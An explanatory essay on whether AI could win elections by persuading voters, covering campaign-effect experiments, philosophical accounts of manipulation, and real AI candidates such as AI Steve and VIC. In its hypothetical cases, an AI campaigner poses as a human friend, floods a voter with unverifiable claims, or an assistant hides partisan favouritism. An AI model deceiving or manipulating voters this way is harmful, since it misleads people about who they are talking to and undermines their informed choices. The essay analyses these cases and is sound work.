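# Could an AI win an election by persuading voters?

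## The question, and how campaigns normally move votes

Election campaigns try to change how people vote and whether they vote at all. They advertise on television and online, send letters, make phone calls and canvass door to door. They can now also use chatbots built on large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. One chatbot can discuss politics with thousands of voters at once and answer each one's objections. Over the past few years, political scientists and AI companies have run experiments to find out how well these systems persuade. Persuasion here means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them, by fair means or not. Manipulation is a narrower and more disputed idea, roughly influence by means other than giving good reasons.

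Whether an AI could win an election by persuading voters depends on the AI's role. It might be an AI candidate, where a campaign promises voters positions or decisions from an AI system, usually with a human as the legal candidate. It might be an AI campaigner, which talks to voters on behalf of a human candidate or a cause, much as a canvasser does. Or it might be a popular assistant that favours one side in its everyday answers without saying so.

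These cases face different obstacles. An AI candidate needs voters to agree with its policies and to accept a machine's judgement in office. An AI campaigner needs people who are willing to talk to it. The assistant already has an audience. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025. But those users came for something else, and an operator who wants to hide the favouritism cannot push very hard. So success in one case would be weak evidence about the other two.

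### Receiving a message and accepting it

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller split persuasion into steps. A voter first has to receive a message, by coming across it and taking it in, and then has to accept it. The share of voters persuaded is roughly the share who receive the message multiplied by the share of recipients who accept it. If one voter in a hundred receives a message, and it changes the votes of four in every hundred recipients, it changes four votes in every ten thousand.

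Most laboratory work on AI persuasion measures only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to sit through the message. Chen and colleagues also tried to measure reception, by buying advertisements on Meta's social networks that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 (under 1%) wrote the chatbot at least two messages. Much of the scepticism about AI and elections comes from doubts about reception. Felix Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, argues that persuasive messages still have to reach people whose attention is already scarce.

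Two of Zaller's axioms, which Masaryk University's *John Zaller's RAS Model* reproduces, explain why the steps tend to work against each other. People who engage more with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it. People resist arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. So the voters most likely to hear an argument against their leanings are also the most likely to reject it, and the inattentive voters who might have accepted it are less likely to hear it.

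In a further step of the model, people answer a survey question by sampling from whatever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come most easily. That alone would make a message's effect look larger after five minutes than after five weeks.

Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) kept this model but thought his book had overstated how much of public opinion political leaders can shape. He was particularly troubled by Gabriel Lenz's finding that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions on issues but give those positions little weight when they vote. So shifting people's opinions on immigration in an experiment doesn't necessarily change their votes.

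Turnout also matters, because a voter who comes to prefer a candidate may still stay at home. In a two-way race, converting someone who would have voted for the rival changes the margin by two votes, while bringing out a supporter who would have stayed at home changes it by one. The rival is also campaigning, possibly with the same software, and two equally good AI campaigners could each sway a fair number of people without changing the result.

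### How researchers measure persuasion

In a survey experiment, researchers might recruit 2,000 voters online and randomly assign 1,000 of them to talk with a chatbot that argues for candidate A. The other 1,000, the control group, talk with the same chatbot about gardening. Suppose that afterwards 44% of the first group intend to vote for A, compared with 40% of the control group. Because assignment was random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so the estimated effect of hearing the case for A is four percentage points.

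Chance also affects the result. With groups of this size, the 95% interval, meaning the range of true effects that fit the result reasonably well, runs from just below zero to a little over eight points. Because that range includes zero, we could not quite tell from this experiment alone whether the bot had any effect. This is why the studies that matter most are either very large or pool many smaller ones.

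Researchers often convert effects into standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread, to compare results across different questions. When voters divide evenly between two candidates, the standard deviation of the vote is 50 percentage points, so one point is 0.02 standard deviations. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) uses this conversion. The four points in the example are about 0.08 standard deviations.

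A different unit causes more trouble. Instead of asking for a vote, researchers may ask people to place themselves between 0 (certain to vote for B) and 100 (certain to vote for A). Take 100 voters, of whom 58 stand at 10, two at 48 and 40 at 90, and suppose that everyone votes for the candidate on their side of 50. A has 40 votes. Now let the average rise by four points:

- If A's 40 supporters each go from 90 to 100, A gains no votes.
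- If everyone moves up by four, the two people at 48 cross the middle and A gains two.
- If five of B's supporters swing all the way from 10 to 90, A gains five.

All three are an effect of "four points" on the scale. Without knowing who moved, nobody can turn it into vote share.

Real results also depend on the measure used. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues showed people a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. On an index of three questions, each with a five-point scale, the video moved people by 0.35 of a point. The share who agreed with the tuition proposal rose by about 13 percentage points. Weeks later, more than half of the movement on the index remained, but only about five of the 13 percentage points did. The two measures cover slightly different questions, so they need not match, but a reader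 who saw only one would judge the size and durability of the effect differently from a reader who saw only the other.

A field experiment randomises people in something close to their ordinary lives, often during a real campaign. In Kalla and Broockman's canvassing studies, a campaign organisation first enrolled voters in a general opinion survey. Its canvassers then knocked on their doors with either a political script or a placebo script, and the organisation later surveyed everyone who had answered the door. Other researchers compare official vote counts between precincts instead of surveying voters.

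Messages usually have much smaller effects in the field than in surveys. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in their survey experiment would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median guess was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%, so even specialists have little idea how much to discount survey effects. *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2020) suggests the discount should be large because experiments test a single message away from the many others in a real election, often when people are not thinking as partisans.

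### What advertisements and canvassing normally achieve

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran the broadest test of advertisements in a presidential race, reported in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. In 29 weeks between March and election day in 2016, they showed new campaign advertisements to fresh samples of Americans, while a control group watched a car insurance advertisement. In total they tested 49 political advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of the candidate it was about by 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5. It moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, which they could not distinguish from zero even with a sample this large.

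The researchers had expected that the small average effect might hide large effects on particular people, but they found little sign of this. Attacks worked about as well as praise. The effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for people inside and outside the battleground states.

Coppock and colleagues also point out that if journals had printed only their statistically significant results on candidates' popularity, readers would have seen four experiments, with apparent effects of up to about half a point in either direction. Readers could then have built theories about why those four advertisements were special. (The largest positive estimate was 0.43, according to the corrected figures in *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*.) Single striking results about AI persuasion call for the same caution.

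For letters, phone calls and canvassing there is the pooled evidence of Kalla and Broockman, who combined 40 earlier field studies and added nine of their own. The earlier studies give these averages:

| Contest and timing | Average effect on vote choice (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
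| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |
| Party primary | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |

An effect of 0.13 points is about one voter in 800. The paper's most generous reading of the evidence is one in 175. Face-to-face and telephone contact should be the strongest kind, but its estimated effect near a general election was 0.58 points when the paper's own studies were included, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. The estimate for primaries is large, but it rests on seven estimates that vary widely, and its interval includes zero. The result for ballot measures is much firmer.

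In late August and early September 2016, canvassers in Ohio raised support for the Democratic candidate for the Senate by about six points. When Kalla and Broockman looked at the same voters again near election day, the effect was gone. The organisation ran the same kind of canvass in the final weeks, and it had no effect even at first. Its canvassers had moved support by about 11 points in Philadelphia's Democratic primary for mayor a year earlier, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the Ohio results.

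A fair objection is that these experiments mostly measure the effect of one more contact in a campaign that has already made thousands. Many tiny effects could add up, and Coppock and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. Advertisements were not clearly more or less effective in battleground states, where people see far more of them, so they think extra advertisements may not become less effective as the total grows. Saturation is a poorer explanation for the canvassing results, since most voters in those studies had received no other persuasive visit.

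A few experiments come closer to testing a whole programme. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight months of online advertising against Donald Trump that cost $8.9 million. The advertising had no average effect on turnout, but turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. This was a real gain for Biden, but small for the money spent. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) compared actual votes between precincts after an online campaign with more than 1.1 million advertisement views and also found a small effect.

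Getting supporters to the polls is more dependable than changing minds. The organisation that failed to shift votes in Ohio raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly two points in the same election. Kalla and Broockman concluded that its canvassers would probably have gained more votes by mobilising supporters than by trying to persuade voters.

### Why well-known partisan contests move least

In a general election, the ballot lists each candidate's party, and most Americans need little else to decide. Over the past few decades, their views on separate issues have lined up with their party, so fewer of them would be drawn to the other side by learning a candidate's position. By the last weeks of the campaign, news coverage has also given them most of the relevant information, and Kalla and Broockman argue that campaigns then mostly repeat it. Primaries and ballot measures give voters no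 party label to rely on, which is consistent with the larger effects campaigns have there. Competition alone cannot explain the difference, because nearly all of those contests were competitive too.

Loyalty only partly explains why campaigns have small persuasive effects. Even an open-minded voter who already knows a lot about a candidate has less reason to change their judgement because of one more fact. In *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, Broockman and Kalla (2023) tried to separate the two explanations with survey experiments on 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential race. They found that people were easier to persuade about the candidate they knew less about. That candidate was usually Biden, and specific information about him had the largest effect, as Kalla explains in a podcast with Grossmann (2022), *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*.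 If this is right, an AI is most likely to persuade voters in obscure local races and ballot measures, and least likely to in the last month of a presidential campaign.

There are exceptions even in general elections. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, Todd Rogers and David Nickerson worked with a group that supported abortion rights. The group surveyed voters and wrote to those who shared its view about the Republican senator's record on abortion, which many of them had wrong. The letters moved the vote by 3.9 points among the people who got them. Kalla and Broockman doubt that many campaigns could copy this, because it needed a senator out of step with his state and a survey that most voters never answer. A chatbot could ask voters for their views during a conversation, if they agreed to talk to it.

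## Telling a convincing argument from manipulation

A chatbot that asks voters what worries them can use a voter's answer to look up a candidate's record on that problem, or to work out what frightens the voter and keep bringing it up. Either approach might change the person's vote, and a survey the next day would show the same change. Most people would object only to the second approach and call it manipulation, but the difference is harder to explain than it seems.

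Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which means giving someone good reasons, and with coercion, which means making the consequences of refusal so bad that the person won't consider refusing. Many kinds of influence fall between these two, and some are harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses the example of dressing up for an interview. An employer learns very little about an applicant from one day's smart clothes, but it would be odd to call them manipulative. A useful account of manipulation has to distinguish dressing up from, say, a guilt trip.

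### Bypassing reason

Guilt trips, peer pressure and exaggeration are forms of manipulation that work on people who are thinking about what to do. They don't fit the common idea that manipulation changes what people do without passing through their thinking. The usual example of that idea is subliminal advertising as films portray it, where a message too brief to notice makes people want a Coke. Advertising that worked like that would plainly be manipulation, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, hardly any everyday manipulation is like this.

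Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, gives the example of a presidential candidate who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture in his speeches to attract religious conservatives. They conclude that he is like them and vote for him. He has plausibly manipulated them, but the quotations worked only because the voters could reason from them to that conclusion.

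A looser definition, on which manipulation is any influence that works on something other than reason, such as emotion, is too broad. Graphic warnings about smoking may teach smokers nothing new, but they are not obviously manipulative. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, imagines someone describing starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will feel sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. He thinks this is clearly not manipulation. Emotions help people notice what matters, and fear is useful when a tornado is coming. A voter who reads about a real danger and feels nothing may judge it less well than a neighbour who is afraid.

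Dry facts can also mislead. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, describes a news channel that reports one crime after another by members of a certain group, until viewers conclude that the group is unusually criminal. The channel never makes that claim, and every report may be true. Gorin has a doctor who wants a patient to turn down a treatment, and so tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it. She would have accepted if he had told her that 90% do. So sorting messages into facts and feelings doesn't tell us which of them manipulate. (Which of them win more votes is a separate question, for experiments.)

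A better version of the idea is that manipulation either bypasses reason or interferes with it. In another of Gorin's examples, officials use a friendly press to frighten the public before proposing a security law that will strengthen their hold on power. Frightened citizens give safety too much weight and don't examine the law properly. This seems right, but it depends on knowing when fear is "too much", which is most of what an account of manipulation was supposed to explain.

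### Hidden influence

The problem with manipulation may be that voters can't see it. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) argues that manipulation is hidden influence, which affects people in ways they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. People can't weigh an influence they don't know about, so it takes away some of their control over the decision. An assistant that quietly favours one party fits this account very well. A related article by the same three researchers, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulation exploits weak points in how a person makes decisions, which software that learns about its users is well placed to find.

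The main objection is that plenty of manipulation happens in the open. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, borrows the example of an estate agent who bakes cookies before a viewing. Buyers may know why the house smells so good and still be swayed by it. Nagging and sulking aren't hidden either. Klenk also worries that this account puts the burden on victims. If manipulation ends as soon as the victim notices it, the obvious remedy is to train victims to notice, when it might be better to stop the people doing it.

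If manipulation requires hiding something, it also matters whether that is the campaign's goal, the psychological effect it relies on, or the way it produced the message. A definition that covers any message whose production is hidden would be too broad, since every unlabelled AI-written leaflet would be manipulative, however fair its contents. Requiring a hidden goal would be too narrow, because a chatbot could announce that it works for candidate A and then say almost anything without counting as manipulative.

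Susser and colleagues object to hidden influence because they think it undermines autonomy, meaning people's ability to run their own lives. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a person can fall for manipulation and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence.

### What the persuader is trying to do

Noggle looks at the persuader's intentions instead. He compares people's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting:

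- Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant to the matter at hand.
- Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do.
- Emotions should suit the facts, and should draw attention to things in proportion to their importance.

Acting manipulatively means trying to move someone away from these ideals. The persuader's own view determines what counts as ideal, just as a statement is a lie if the speaker believes it is false, even if it turns out to be true.

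This explains why the same technique can be fine in one case and manipulative in another. Someone who makes you afraid of a danger they take seriously is giving you a kind of advice, while someone who thinks the danger is trivial is leading you astray. Noggle accepts the awkward result that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone, because he thinks the fear is justified, while a cynic giving the same speech would be. Noggle adds that the sincere racist may be doing something worse than manipulation, but many people will feel that an account based only on the speaker gives too little weight to the audience, who have been frightened by falsehoods.

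The account fits software even less well, because it is doubtful whether a chatbot has intentions, and the people who run it may not have bad ones. Klenk describes website tools that try out different designs and automatically keep whichever sells most. The site's owner may end up with a manipulative page without meaning to mislead a customer. A campaign could choose its messages the same way.

Gorin objects instead that manipulators sometimes offer good reasons. In his example, a candidate named Green cares only about global warming but knows she can't win on it. She finds out from pollsters which other policies are popular, adopts them, argues for them well and wins. She then pushes through emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. If the popular policies were also the right ones, her voters acted on good reasons, yet Gorin still thinks she manipulated them. The example is not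 decisive, since Noggle could reply that she kept her voters from giving due weight to what she would do in office, which was very relevant to their choice. But it is hard to dismiss Gorin's explanation that manipulators care about whether a reason works, and that sometimes a good reason works best.

Klenk builds his own account on this indifference. He proposes that manipulation is influence that aims to be effective and whose method is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the audience. Whether a message is manipulative therefore depends on why the persuader chose it. If a campaign uses AI to make an advertisement showing foreign-looking people because those images are best at stirring up xenophobia, the advertisement is manipulative, even if nobody wants voters to believe anything false. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that breaking the rules for good beliefs and emotions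 is usually a side effect of manipulation, so Noggle was wrong to make it the aim.

Klenk's account covers systems without intentions, because we can also ask what a piece of software is for. A recommender functions manipulatively when it shows political videos because they keep people watching, even if nobody planned the manipulation.

This definition may cover nearly everything. Klenk admits that all generative AI might count as manipulative, which would make the word useless for telling good systems from bad ones. Ordinary campaigning might count too. If a campaign tests ten accurate leaflets and prints the one that wins the most support, it has chosen that leaflet for its effectiveness. One could answer that the campaign wrote all ten to inform voters before picking one, but it isn't clear how much of the process has to aim at giving reasons.

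Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if it had been trying to reveal reasons to this particular user. Researchers could only guess at this for a human canvasser, but they could run the same conversation with a chatbot twice under different instructions. Somebody would still have to judge which version gave the voter better reasons.

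### What voters would think with more time

Tarsney judges a statement by its effect on the audience rather than by the persuader's state of mind. He imagines people in "semi-ideal conditions", who have seen all the publicly available information relevant to a choice and have had enough time to think about it. He calls a statement manipulative if it tends to move people's behaviour further from what they would endorse under those conditions, and deceptive if it does the same to their beliefs.

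For beliefs, we can put this in numbers. Let *p* be the probability that a voter gives to some claim before talking to a chatbot, *p*′ the probability afterwards, and *q* the one she would endorse after proper research. The conversation was deceptive if |*p*′ − *q*| is greater than |*p* − *q*|. Suppose she starts at 40% and would settle on 60%:

- If the chatbot leaves her at 55%, it has brought her closer.
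- If it leaves her at 30%, it has deceived her.
- If it leaves her at 85%, it has also deceived her, because she is now 25 points out instead of 20.

Under Tarsney's definition, exaggerating in favour of the truth can count as deception. The definition concerns what a statement tends to do, so one misled listener wouldn't be enough to show that a statement is deceptive. Choices usually can't be measured on a scale, and for them he asks only whether a statement tends to make someone pick an option that they would consider worse after research.

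Tarsney doesn't assume that people reason well in semi-ideal conditions. If he did, someone would have to decide what good reasoning leads to, and AI developers could end up steering users towards conclusions the developers favoured. He wants a standard that would rule out, for example, a system that hides evidence about side effects so that people will believe, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. He also wants researchers to be able, in principle, to apply the standard by giving people the information and the time and seeing what they conclude.

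The strongest objection to this account is that it ignores how people reach their views. If a chatbot lies to a voter and flatters her until she supports the candidate she would have chosen anyway after a month of study, then on this account it has deceived her but has not manipulated her vote. Tarsney accepts that he is judging outcomes and not process. He points out that people often do well to trust a reliable adviser without thinking much, so a lack of deliberation can't be the problem in itself.

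Tarsney says that measuring this properly is not remotely realistic at scale, because it would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and campaigns will probably use their own modified versions. As a shortcut, he considers having users ask the chatbot whether a day of independent research would change their minds. This could help, but users may not think to ask, and a capable system could discourage them from asking.

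### Two tests of the method

These accounts are mostly ways to judge a single act of influence. Another approach is to judge a method by how it performs over many uses, for both true and false claims.

In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a 2017 Slate Star Codex essay about arguing with political opponents, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander calls a method an asymmetric weapon if it works better for people who are right. Logical debate is one, he argues, because under good conditions the side that is right can find more evidence and better arguments. He considers rhetoric and documentaries symmetric because they can help either side. With documentaries, the side with the better film-maker tends to win. Alexander would still use symmetric weapons, because opponents will, but he expects no lasting progress from them.

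In the comments on *Hacking humans*, Armstrong (2017) suggests a test for AI. If an AI can convince any human of any belief under certain conditions, such as a twenty-minute text conversation, those conditions don't limit its power enough, and the process is unlikely to track the truth. He notes that people tend to judge methods of persuasion partly by their strength, so they accept a quiet chat but consider it brainwashing to keep someone awake for twenty days while repeating one message. He fears that an AI could achieve the same results as brainwashing through a quiet chat.

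A numerical example connects the two tests. Suppose an AI argues for true and false claims equally often. If it convinces 60% of listeners when the claim is true and 20% when it is false, three out of four convinced listeners end up with a true belief. If it convinces everyone either way, which is the situation Armstrong describes, only half of them do, and being convinced is no evidence that the claim is true. The share is also half if the AI convinces 6% of listeners either way, so an AI that rarely persuades anyone can be as bad a guide to the truth as one that always does.

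Armstrong says his condition is sufficient for manipulation but not necessary, so passing his test doesn't show that a method is honest. Ordinary campaign methods all pass, including the dishonest ones, because none of them comes close to convincing everyone.

Alexander's test catches more, but somebody has to know who is right before applying it. That is possible for a claim about unemployment figures but much harder for a vote, because well-informed people who want different things can reasonably choose different candidates. Alexander also concedes that the ideal conditions for debate may never occur in real life. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* cites Davis Kingsley's warning that a method can favour the wrong side. People's choice of method also doesn't show whether they are honest, since a liar can take part in a debate and an honest person can make a moving film.

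In the same essay, Alexander says he thinks a productive debate needs two people who talk directly, by choice and without an audience, and who each accept that the other might change their mind. An AI campaigner can offer a private and patient conversation, which most political arguments don't. But it can't meet the last condition, because its instructions commit it to one side whatever the voter says.

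### Four cases

To see how far the accounts disagree, imagine an AI campaigner working against a sitting mayor. It might do any of these things:

- **One-sided statistics.** It tells a voter that burglaries rose by 12% under the mayor, which is true. It doesn't mention that violent crime fell by a third.
- **A frightening story.** It describes how a family nearly drowned when the river flooded their street, after the mayor had cancelled a flood wall. The story is accurate.
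- **A false friend.** It poses as a person, befriends a lonely voter over several weeks, and then mentions which candidate it prefers.
- **Forty claims.** It makes forty specific claims about the mayor in ten minutes, and the voter has no chance to check any of them.

| Account | One-sided statistics | Frightening story | False friend | Forty claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, read strictly | No | No | No | No |
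| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Only if the voter couldn't easily discover the omission | No | Yes | Probably not, since she can see that she isn't keeping up |
| Leading astray (Noggle) | Yes, if the campaign thinks the missing figure matters | Only if the campaign thinks the fear is excessive | Yes | Yes, if the campaign means to swamp her |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Yes, if their effect alone explains the choice | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
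| Choices people would reject (Tarsney) | Yes, if the full figures would change her mind | Yes, if studying the flood risk would | Only if she would regret the vote after studying the race | Yes, if checking the claims would change her mind |

The accounts come closest to agreeing that the false friend is manipulation. Read strictly, the bypassing account doesn't count it, because the voter is reasoning when she takes the word of someone who seems to have earned her trust. Gorin has a similar case in which a man spends two months giving a woman sound advice and telling her true things so that she will believe a lie he plans to tell later. He has to leave the country before he can tell it. Gorin thinks the man was manipulating her all along, and weeks of pleasant conversation before a political recommendation seem no different.

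On Tarsney's account, the bot has certainly deceived the voter about who she is talking to, but whether it has manipulated her vote depends on whether she would stand by that vote after studying the race. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) takes the opposite view, treating deception, including an AI passing itself off as human, as harmful in the process itself. That seems closer to what most voters would say if they found out. Admitting to being a bot may not solve the problem either. The Blog of the APA's *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (2025) separates misleading content from the harm of believing an AI system to be a friend or a therapist, and someone could believe that about an openly artificial system. The method does badly on Alexander's test with or without the disguise, because a bot is equally good company whichever candidate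 it recommends.

The one-sided statistics are the most ordinary of the four cases, and whether they are manipulative depends on facts that voters can't see. If the campaign's staff believe that burglary is the only crime figure relevant to this voter, then on Noggle's account they have done nothing manipulative. The case is harder to judge if no member of staff chose the figure. Tarsney points out that a campaign's AI could send misleading messages to individual voters without anyone on the staff knowing. Klenk could still ask what the system was selecting for. In defence of the campaign, voters expect candidates to present themselves favourably, and the mayor can reply with the figure on violent crime. That defence is weaker if the conversation is private and the mayor never learns what the bot told the voter.

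Whether the frightening story is manipulative depends almost entirely on the size of the danger. Suppose the voter's street has a one in fifty chance of flooding in any year. Over twenty years that comes to about one in three, and a vivid story may help her take seriously a risk she would otherwise ignore. If she lives on a hill and the flood was a freak event, the same story gives her a fear that doesn't fit her situation. Noggle and Tarsney would usually agree about these cases if the campaign knows the real risk. They disagree when the campaign is sincerely mistaken, because an honest error can be manipulation on Tarsney's account but not on Noggle's.

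Forty claims in ten minutes is one every fifteen seconds. Noggle counts flooding someone's attention with irrelevant information as manipulation, because it crowds out what they need to think about. It is less clear whether forty relevant claims would also be manipulation on his account. Even if each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, four of the forty will be false on average, and the chance that all are true is about 1.5%. A voter who can't check the claims will probably remember the general impression but forget which ones it rested on. The method may even favour the side that is wrong, because inventing a claim takes much less time than refuting one.

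Klenk objects to settling this disagreement by calling anything manipulative that meets at least one of the criteria, because that definition would include every criterion's false positives. Others, including Shlomo Cohen in *An Elusive Concept* (2025), suspect that no definition exists. Cohen also argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, because small amounts of it keep social life running smoothly. Most philosophers view manipulation less favorably, but few think it is wrong in all circumstances.

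Anne Barnhill, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests naming the specific feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether it is a problem. This suits elections well because different objectionable features have different remedies. Labelling the bot would show the voter that the false friend isn't human, but it would do nothing about the forty claims. Sending her a written list of the claims with sources would let her check them at her own pace, and the campaign could still make every claim that was true.

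## An AI candidate as a test, and how such candidates have fared

To judge whether a campaign message is manipulative, outsiders often need facts they can't get, such as why the campaign chose it. Election results are public. So it is tempting to look for a simpler test of whether AI can manipulate voters: put an AI on the ballot and see if it wins. The reasoning goes like this:

1. An AI candidate has no career, family or local friends to recommend it, so it can win votes only by persuading people.
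2. If it wins, persuasion decided the election.
3. Persuasion powerful enough to put a machine in office must exploit weaknesses in how voters think.
4. AI can therefore manipulate voters, and so could any politician with similar software.

By the same reasoning, if AI candidates keep losing, voters must be hard to manipulate. Most people would have doubts about electing a machine, so a win would be surprising, but its cause would be much less clear.

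### What a win could show

Some people would vote for an AI to protest against everyone else on the ballot. In 2024 the Belarusian opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya put forward a chatbot called Yas Gaspadar as a candidate for parliament, on a platform of free elections. Popular Science's *AI candidates are running for office* quotes her on his main advantage: "He cannot be arrested!" A Belarusian who backed Gaspadar would have been protesting against the regime, and might not have read anything the chatbot wrote.

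Novelty helps too, because it brings attention that minor candidates usually lack. The result also depends on the other candidates. In a field of nine, someone can come first with little more than 11% of the vote, and a win over a mayor on trial for fraud would be very weak evidence of an AI's ability to persuade voters.

So far every AI on a ballot has had a human running on its behalf, so it is hard to tell how much of the support was for the AI and how much was for the person. Victor Miller, who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, on behalf of a chatbot, told voters that legally they would be choosing him and that "you need to trust me".

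Voters may also choose an AI candidate because they already agree with its platform. AI Steve, a chatbot that ran for the British Parliament, had a platform that included a four-day working week and incentives for commuters to buy electric cars. Someone who already supports a four-day week can vote for AI Steve for that reason, as they would for a human candidate, without having been persuaded or manipulated.

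Even if we could rule all this out and knew that the AI's arguments had won the election, the AI might not have exploited anyone's weaknesses. It could have persuaded voters with good reasons, as a teacher does when convincing a whole class that the Earth goes round the Sun. In experiments summarised by AEI, an American think tank, chatbots persuaded people best when they discussed evidence calmly and acknowledged people's concerns. Storytelling, testimonials and attempts to stir up anger worked less well.

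The chatbots aren't necessarily honest, since the evidence they offer can be false. 404 Media reports a warning from one of the studies that chatbots optimised for political persuasion may make more misleading claims. But an AI could evidently win votes without the emotional tricks people tend to think of when they worry about manipulation. Researchers would have to read the conversations to find out whether it had misled anyone, because the vote count wouldn't show it.

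### What a loss could show

A voter can like an AI candidate's proposals and still reasonably refuse to put a machine, or a person who obeys one, in office. Popular Science points out that a chatbot can't easily do the face-to-face bargaining that takes up much of a politician's day, and that it may invent facts. People may also want a mayor they can question in public and hold responsible for mistakes.

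An AI candidate's vote share alone doesn't show how persuasive it was, because the share also depends on how many voters would accept an AI in office. If an AI convinces 60% of voters that its policies are best, but only 10% of those voters would let an AI govern, it gets 6% of the vote. An AI that convinces only 10% of voters would also get 6% if 60% of the voters it convinced would accept an AI in office.

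Surveys could measure how many votes a candidate loses for being an AI. In polls that Popular Science cites, 58% of American adults were concerned that AI would help to spread misinformation before the 2024 presidential election, and a similar share were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But these questions are about AI in general, and someone who worries about AI can still prefer an AI candidate to a human opponent. A better survey would show everyone the same platform and randomly describe the candidate as an ordinary politician, one who takes advice from an AI, or one who promises to obey it. The differences in support would show how much voters mind the AI, whatever they think of the platform.

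A single election would be weak evidence of whether AI can manipulate voters on a large scale, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that it can. You expect an AI candidate to win one race in ten if it can, and one in twenty if it can't, because of protest votes, luck and weak rivals. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a win should raise your 20% to 33%, and a loss should lower it to 19%. Both assumed win rates are on the high side for AI candidates, and if we scaled them both down, a loss would be even weaker evidence.

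### The candidates so far

In 2018, Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, in the western suburbs of Tokyo, on a promise that AI would help run the city, but lost. The businessman Steve Endacott also lost when he stood in Brighton Pavilion at the 2024 British general election as the human behind AI Steve.

Endacott's company made AI Steve. According to Popular Science, voters could ask the chatbot about its policies or suggest new ones, and the system summarised the conversations so that Endacott could use them in his platform. He said he would attend Parliament in person and vote as AI Steve's policies required, even when he disagreed. The chatbot could reportedly hold 10,000 conversations at once, but that capacity helps a candidate only if thousands of voters want to talk to it.

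The records are better for VIC, or Virtual Integrated Citizen, the chatbot behind Miller's campaign in Cheyenne. Miller, a library employee, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4 and said it had an IQ of 155. He promised to let it make every decision and called himself its "meat avatar", the body that would carry them out.

Ballotpedia's *Victor Miller* reports that Miller received 327 of 11,041 votes (3.0%) in the August 2024 primary and came fourth of six named candidates. The sitting mayor, Patrick Collins, won 57%. Miller would have needed more than eight times as many votes to overtake Rick Coppinger, who came second and faced Collins in November.

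Denver7's *Cheyenne's 'AI for mayor' concedes* took this as a sign that voters overwhelmingly preferred human decision-making. That may be true, but the figures are weak evidence for it. Two conventional candidates, Buddy Tennant and Justin Nadeau, won 292 and 288 votes, slightly fewer than Miller, so 3% may be roughly what any little-known candidate could expect against Collins. Or Miller may have lost many votes because people distrusted AI and gained about as many from publicity. He had more or less expected to lose, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Candidate behind 'AI for mayor' loses the primary* (2024). The count also doesn't show how many of the town's voters had ever talked to VIC.

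Officials had refused to put VIC's name on the ballot. According to Laramie County's *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (2024), Wyoming law allows only qualified electors, meaning people entitled to vote, to be candidates. A candidate may use the name by which people generally know him, but Miller had repeatedly told interviewers that he and VIC were separate, so the county concluded that VIC could not be his name.

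In May 2026 Miller tried again, this time for the Republican nomination to the US Senate, and applied to appear on the ballot as "Victor". The office of Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, rejected the application because it broke the rules on ballot names. It asked Miller to apply again and to confirm that he was a qualified elector and not a bot. He instead went to court, on 28 May according to Ballot Access News.

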